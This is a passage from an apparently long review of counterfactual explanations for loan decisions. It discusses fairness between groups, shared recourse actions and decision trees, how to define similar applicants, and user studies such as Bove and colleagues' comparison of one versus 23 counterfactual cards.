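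Cavus and Yardimci then adjusted the training data to try to make the predictions fairer. Giving some cases more weight made many predictions fairer but raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. On a dataset with 20 attributes, that increase is equivalent to moving one attribute by another 9 per cent of its range. Another method, which duplicates or drops cases near the decision boundary, cut the gap in margin from 0.200 to 0.093. They recommend this method, but the differences between the adjustments in margin and in number of changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58 and 0.71). Only the differences in distance were statistically significant.

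The choice of explainer mattered more than the type of model. Dandl and colleagues' genetic method had gaps between groups close to zero in both distance and number of changes. The worst method returned the nearest real case with the better decision. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that such methods penalise groups with few cases in the data. Methods that start from real cases did well in the stability experiments, so an explainer that is stable for neighbouring applicants may still disadvantage one group.

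Setting negative gaps to zero means that chance differences count only when they go against the disadvantaged group, so the average burden would be above zero even if neither group were worse off. On the German data, only 14 refused people belonged to the disadvantaged group. Cavus and Yardimci also compared whole groups without matching people on their finances, so a gap could arise because one group's refused applicants start further from approval. Each person received a single counterfactual, so the results don't show whether a diverse set would narrow the gaps.

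### One list for both groups

Ezzeddine and colleagues tried to achieve fairness between individuals and between groups at once. Their method learns by trial and error to produce a single list of up to five actions, such as raising income by 5,000, for all refused people. Each person then uses the closest action that works. The method aims for three things:

- a high share of people with at least one working action;
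- similar shares in both groups;
- the same number of widely effective actions for each group, where an action must work for at least 60 per cent of the people.

Ezzeddine and colleagues define individual fairness as similar people getting similar counterfactuals, but they measure it by the share of people with a working action. That share can be high even if similar people need entirely different actions.

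In a test on predicting Alzheimer's disease, a single list of counterfactual options worked for 85 per cent of one gender and 86 per cent of the other. Giving each of three clusters of similar cases its own list raised the figures to between 92 and 100 per cent, but the gap between the genders grew to 8 points in one cluster. DiCE, which gave each person separate options, worked for everyone.

The shared actions sometimes required smaller changes than DiCE's explanations. On the Adult data, the shared actions required an average move of 0.08, compared with 0.25 for DiCE, which ran with random sampling instead of its usual search. On police data about the risk of involvement in crime, the shared actions required about 0.27 and DiCE's explanations about 0.22. NICE, which starts from the nearest real case, required at most 0.10.

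Both groups always had the same number of widely effective actions, for instance three each on the Alzheimer's data. But the method has no term for how much the actions differ, so all three could raise the same attribute by different amounts. The actions may also be impractical. On the police data, one of the two attributes the method could change was a person's age at their latest arrest.

### Giving a whole group the same action

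Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation Trees*, go further and give everyone in a group the same single action. A decision tree sorts people by a few questions, and each leaf of the tree holds one action for everyone who reaches it. The best tree minimises

average of (cost + γ · failure) + λ · number of leaves

Failure is 1 if the action doesn't change the decision about a person and 0 if it does. A tree with one leaf that tells people to do nothing has an action cost of 0 and fails for everyone, so its score is γ + λ. The best tree can't have a higher score, and each leaf adds λ, so it has at most (γ + λ)/λ leaves. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 11 leaves.

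Suppose the lender has refused Ana, Ben and Eve, who has an income of 12 and a debt of 11.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual for each | Earn 9 more | Repay 9 | Repay 1 |
| One action that works for all | Repay 10 | Repay 10 | Repay 10 |
| One action that may fail for some | Repay 9 (refused again) | Repay 9 | Repay 9 |
| Two groups, split at a debt of 15 | Repay 10 | Repay 10 | Repay 1 |

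Giving every applicant the same action raises the average change from 6.3 to 10, and Eve repays ten times as much as she needs to. Splitting the applicants into two groups brings the average down to 7, but it puts some similar people in different groups. An applicant with an income of 12 and a debt of 14 would be in Eve's group, repay one thousand and be refused again.

Kanamori and colleagues show why such lines can still be an improvement. In their example, a company tries to keep two sales employees by offering one a $12,000 raise and moving the other to human resources. The second employee asks, "Why am I transferred?" Under their tree, the employees still get different actions, but the reason is a difference in their performance ratings, which gives them a rule both can check, unlike Ana and Ben.

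On data about employees who might leave, the trees' actions failed for 32 per cent of new cases, and the average cost was 0.38. Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, measure cost by the attribute that moves furthest in the ranking of the population, so a cost of 0.38 means overtaking 38 per cent of people on that attribute. They replaced Kanamori and colleagues' random search with one that finds the best trees of a given size. With one model on German credit data, the failure rate fell from 31 to 3 per cent and the cost from 0.13 to 0.11, so many of the earlier failures came from the search rather than from sharing actions between people.

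On the larger Adult dataset, with the same type of model, the best shared actions still failed for 17 per cent of people, at a cost of 0.35. The comparison doesn't show how much of this cost comes from sharing, because none of the methods was designed to give each person their own lowest-cost action.

A tree with one action per leaf can't offer diverse options, but a leaf could hold several actions. Ana and Ben's leaf could offer "earn 10 more, or repay 10", which would work for both. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) also points out that rules can summarise diverse options compactly. But in Chatzis and colleagues' tests, that paper's method failed for 57 to 78 per cent of people on German credit data.

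### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues consider defining similarity one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of job applicants, where it is unclear how similar someone with a bachelor's degree and a year's experience is to someone with a master's degree and the same experience.

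One way to decide who counts as similar is to ask people. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to use a human arbiter, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests having experts score a small sample of pairs. However, a sample can't guarantee fair treatment for every pair.

In their credit study, Popoola and Sheppard leave the choice of relevant attributes to experts. Their list for the German data includes age and number of dependants, while their list for the Adult data omits education because it might stand in for gender. Another expert could reasonably choose different attributes, which would change the matches and scores.

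The test needs a second definition, of how similar two pieces of advice are. Ana's and Ben's letters are equal when compared by cost but very different when compared by attributes. Testers have to choose this definition, too, before they see the results.

### Equal letters and unequal burdens

Two applicants with identical files can receive identical explanations that are harder for one of them to act on. If one can work longer hours and the other cares for a child, reaching an income of 40 may be easy for the first and impossible for the second. A longer list that also offers reaching a debt of 10 may help the second applicant. Popoola and Sheppard's survey calls people's equal ability to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness", and notes that no existing measure captures it.

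A longer list can also expose unequal treatment by the model. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a debt of at most 10, and otherwise requires an income of at least 40 from men and 45 from women. It refuses a man and a woman who both have an income of 31 and a debt of 18. The nearest counterfactual for both is "debt 10", so if their letters gave only one option, they would be identical. If the letters gave both options, the man's would list "income 40, or debt 10" and the woman's "income 45, or debt 10", and comparing them would reveal the different income requirements.

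The usual scores would not show this difference, because both applicants have two options that would get them the loan, and the nearest is at distance 8 for each. The income route, however, is at distance 14 for the woman and 9 for the man, which matters only to someone who can't repay debt. A fairness test of diverse sets therefore has to compare the distance of each route separately.

Making the letters identical would hide the difference again. The lender could send both applicants "income 45, or debt 10", which is valid advice for each but sets the man's income target five thousand higher than necessary. The identical letters would satisfy the Equivalence axiom, the strictest version of similar treatment, for these two people. Dwork and colleagues' condition has the same weakness, because a classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities always meets it.

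Shared actions can conceal inequality in a similar way. Chatzis and colleagues computed 4,142 trees for the Adult data, each with a different balance between cost and failure. In 96.4 per cent of them, the sum of cost and failure was higher for women than for men, by 0.093 on average across all the trees. The gap was narrower among trees whose actions rarely fail but have a high cost. Some other methods return only one solution, usually one with low failure and high cost, so an auditor who relied on them would underestimate the disadvantage to women.

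## Studies with people who are shown several counterfactuals

A list of options helps applicants only if they can read and use it. The experiments with algorithms scored the lists with formulas or, in Mothilal and colleagues' case, with a simulated reader, but a few researchers have asked people.

### One card or twenty-three

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) compares showing people one counterfactual with showing them several. Bove's doctoral thesis, *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (2023), gives the detailed results.

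Participants read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance graphic designer who wants a loan to furnish a new flat in Bordeaux. Swann has borrowed before and expects approval, but an online platform rates Swann's ability to repay as insufficient and offers an explanation. The platform used a random forest trained on the German credit data. DiCE generated 23 counterfactuals for Swann, each changing one or two attributes.

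The researchers recruited 112 people with little or no knowledge of AI or finance for a laboratory study in Paris, and analysed the answers of 109. Each person saw one of three versions of the platform:

- one card with a single counterfactual;
- a grid of 23 cards, each with a different counterfactual;
- the same 23 cards with tools for comparing them.

In the third version, each card showed the old value struck through beside the new one, along with a domain expert's rating of how feasible the change was. Participants could also group the cards by type of change, or keep only the closest card for each distinct set of changed attributes.

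The researchers measured understanding by asking participants whether they agreed with certain statements, for example that a loan ten months shorter would have led to a good rating. Seven statements concerned a card that all three groups had, and another seven were only for people with 23 cards. Participants also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire and answered open questions.

| Result | One card | 23 cards | 23 cards with tools |
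|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, shared questions (out of 7) | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Average correct answers, all questions (out of 14) | – | 9.78 | 9.66 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who wrote that they were satisfied | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| People who found the explanations complex | 9 | 17 | 17 |

People with 23 cards answered about one more of the seven shared questions correctly than people with one card. The difference is 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but with about 36 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.6 questions. The comparison tools did not improve understanding.

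The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. The rise from 2.1 to 2.5 could be due to chance, and only the rise to 2.9, with the tools, was statistically significant. Bove and colleagues report in their abstract that several examples improved both understanding and satisfaction, and Laugel and colleagues repeat this in their review of diverse methods, but the detailed results support the claim about satisfaction only for people who also had the tools.

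Most participants were dissatisfied whichever version they saw, and 65 of the 109 said so in writing. Bove suspects that the counterfactuals were part of the reason, because DiCE did not suit the random forest and produced some strange advice. One card required an unrealistically large change in the loan amount, and some recommended more savings while others recommended less.

In other experiments too, understanding and satisfaction often don't improve together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions without reliably making them more confident, and another in which satisfaction and trust rose but predictions did not improve. A lender that only asked applicants whether they liked their letters could therefore choose a format that is no easier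 to understand.

### What people took from the cards

The shared questions were about a card that everyone had, so one card was enough to answer them. The other 22 may have helped by giving people practice in reading cards. If so, 23 nearly identical cards might have helped just as much. Bove studied only the number of counterfactuals, not how much they differed, and so calls them "plural" instead of "diverse". A test of diversity would have to compare, for example, "income 40, or debt 10" with "income 40, or income 45".

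The open answers suggest which differences people notice. The researchers judged that 21 people with 23 cards had only partly understood them. Most of these people named attributes that Swann should change but left out the new values, and only one gave the figures. This fits the argument of Laugel and colleagues that differences between actions are easier to see than other kinds of difference. The evidence is weak, because nobody had asked for figures, but someone who remembers "earn more" and forgets "40" could also stop too early.

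Fifteen people with 23 cards believed that they could combine changes from different cards. One of them advised Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, which are changes from three separate cards. Combining whole cards usually means doing more than necessary, and combining parts of cards can fail. For example, the lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20, and Ana's two cards might list "income 38 and debt 18" and "income 33 and debt 13". If she takes the easier target from each, she has an income of 33 and a debt of 18, and the lender refuses her again. The tools hardly affected this mistake, which eight people made without them and seven with them.

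Seeing more cards may have led people to guess less. When asked to explain the refusal, 21 people who saw one card added their own theories, such as that Swann needed a savings account or a stable job, compared with 15 who saw 23 cards and 11 who had the tools. The tools also seemed to help people choose feasible options, which ten people did with them and four without, although the cards in the version with tools displayed feasibility ratings. The researchers sorted the answers without knowing which version each person had seen, but they did not check whether independent readers would sort them the same way.

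### Which option people choose

People may not want the nearest counterfactual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 41 participants. The researchers first estimated how much weight each person gave to changes in each attribute, using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into a score for each item. They then offered each person two counterfactuals, one closest by ordinary distance and one closer under that person's own weights. On average, participants chose the second 80.2 per cent of the time.

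Ana's income route has length 9 and her debt route has length 10. If she finds it twice as hard to earn a thousand as to repay a thousand, the income route counts as 18 and she will prefer to repay. The usual argument for offering both routes is that the lender doesn't know which she finds harder. But the experiment equally supports asking Ana about her preferences and sending her the one option that fits them. It also doesn't show whether people can find the best option in a longer list, because participants never had more than two to choose from.

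A lender could also let applicants explore the options themselves. According to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), people who tried the interactive tool GAM Coach liked being able to ask what-if questions, but sometimes found its suggestions confusing because they seemed counterintuitive. Some of Bove's participants had the same complaint about their cards.

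Diverse counterfactuals did not help people in a test of *ACTER*, which looks for sequences of actions that would have kept a trained agent from failing. Participants saw car crashes in a simulated highway task. Some were told which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while others were told only which action to change. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified and corrected the failure. The researchers suspect that counterfactuals alone can't explain an agent's behaviour to non-experts in such a complex task. Because they varied how much each explanation revealed, the result is weak evidence about the number of options.

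Ratings of single counterfactuals can't settle the matter either. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, each participant rated twelve counterfactuals one at a time, on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. "Income 45" might get high ratings this way, although it is useless to someone who has already read "income 40".

### The limit of five options

Leofante and Potyka generated at most five counterfactuals per instance "to limit the cognitive load on the user". Their experiments used datasets, not human participants, so they did not test whether five is the right number. The other studies don't answer this question either. Bove and colleagues compared one option with 23 and tested no number in between.

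Their results suggest that a long list is less harmful than one might expect, since people with 23 cards understood more than people with one. They also complained more often of complexity, but of the 17 people who complained despite having the tools, only two blamed the number of examples, while seven blamed their own lack of knowledge about loans. The researchers did not measure how much mental effort it took to read 23 cards, and Bove recommends repeating the experiment with fewer cards. Mothilal and colleagues suspected that two might be enough, but that was for a simulated reader, which does not get tired.

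The number of options is also a poor measure of the work involved. Five options contain five figures if each changes one attribute, and twenty if each changes four. One FICO applicant in Russell's study received an option that changed 13 attributes, which is probably harder to use than several short ones.

The limit on list length also affects stability. Cara's and Dan's letters matched when they listed three options and differed when they listed two. If people can use longer lists, lenders can send more stable letters, because fewer options will fall just outside the limit.

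### Analogies for medical students

Laugel and colleagues base their argument from education on *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988). Spiro and colleagues held open-ended discussions with medical students and found misconceptions that they traced to reliance on a single analogy. Students who compare blood vessels to household plumbing, for example, tend to think only of the resistance of rigid pipes. They neglect the effects of vessels that stretch and of a heart that pumps in pulses, even though most have been taught the full account.

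Spiro and colleagues propose adding analogies, each chosen to correct a particular fault in an earlier one. Comparing a muscle fibre to a rowing crew shows that many small parts contribute to the pull, but it wrongly suggests that they all pull at the same moment and leaves out the limit on how far the fibre can stretch. Comparing the fibre to a woven finger trap, which extends only so far, adds that limit. The student then combines the analogies in a single mental picture and focuses on whichever one suits the question.

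There is less evidence for this remedy than for the problem. Spiro and colleagues had not completed formal tests of their procedure and relied on informal experience with it. They also say that keeping track of several analogies takes considerable mental effort. Their work therefore does not establish that good understanding requires several analogies, although Laugel and colleagues imply that it does.

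The diagnosis applies to loan letters better than the remedy does. If Ana reads only "income 40", she may conclude that her income was the only reason for the refusal. Reading "debt 10" as well would correct this. Students kept their misconceptions even when teachers warned them about an analogy's limits, so a note in Ana's letter that there are other routes to approval might not be enough.

But an analogy is partly false, while a valid counterfactual is true but incomplete. A teacher picks the second analogy to correct the mistake that the first one causes, whereas a diversity measure based on distance may pick "income 60", which corrects no mistake. Students also meet the analogies one at a time, with guidance on how they fit together. Applicants get the whole list at once, and the 15 people who mixed changes from different cards had to work out for themselves how the cards were related.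 Spiro and colleagues recommend their method for advanced learners of complex subjects and warn that complexity can confuse beginners. A developer who studies a model over several weeks is more like these advanced learners than an applicant is.

### Reactions to someone else's letter

None of these studies showed participants the advice a similar person had received. Leofante and Potyka write that similar users would expect similar explanations, and cite Hancox-Li, whose argument is philosophical. Jiang and colleagues found no user tests in the papers they surveyed. The case for stability therefore rests on argument rather than on evidence of how users react.

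People might react strongly to instability. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* also cites work by VanNostrand, who found that people's satisfaction depended heavily on whether an explanation agreed with their sense of fairness and whether they felt able to act on it. Ana might think it unfair that the lender told her to earn more but told Ben to repay debt, or she might accept that both answers were true. She would know about the difference only if she saw Ben's letter, so more people may encounter instability when they reapply and get different advice.

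Bove offers a reason to test diverse letters too. A classification Bove drew from the literature lists diversity and instability as two sources of contradiction. Explanations are "unstable" if an explainer's answers for several instances conflict, and "competing" if the parts of one explanation conflict, as when Swann's cards recommended both more and less savings. Either kind can leave people wondering why the explanations differ. Giving Ana and Ben both options removes the difference between their letters, but if the options seem to contradict each other, each letter may be confusing on its own. An experiment could show people both letters, with one option each or with two, and ask whether they consider the lender fair.

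### Invented refusals

Everyone in Bove's experiment judged Swann's refusal instead of one of their own. Judging the same case made the groups easy to compare, but it removed the main reason for offering several options, because participants could only guess which one would suit Swann. Participants also had the cards in front of them while answering, so their scores reflect how well they could read the cards, not what they would remember months later.

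The 41 people who chose between two counterfactuals expressed their own preferences, but they did not have to make the change they chose. Someone who thinks a higher income is the easier route may look for better-paid work for a year and not find it. None of the researchers followed participants to see whether anyone acted on an explanation or got a better decision. A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive one, three or ten options, and recording a year later who had reapplied and who had got the loan.
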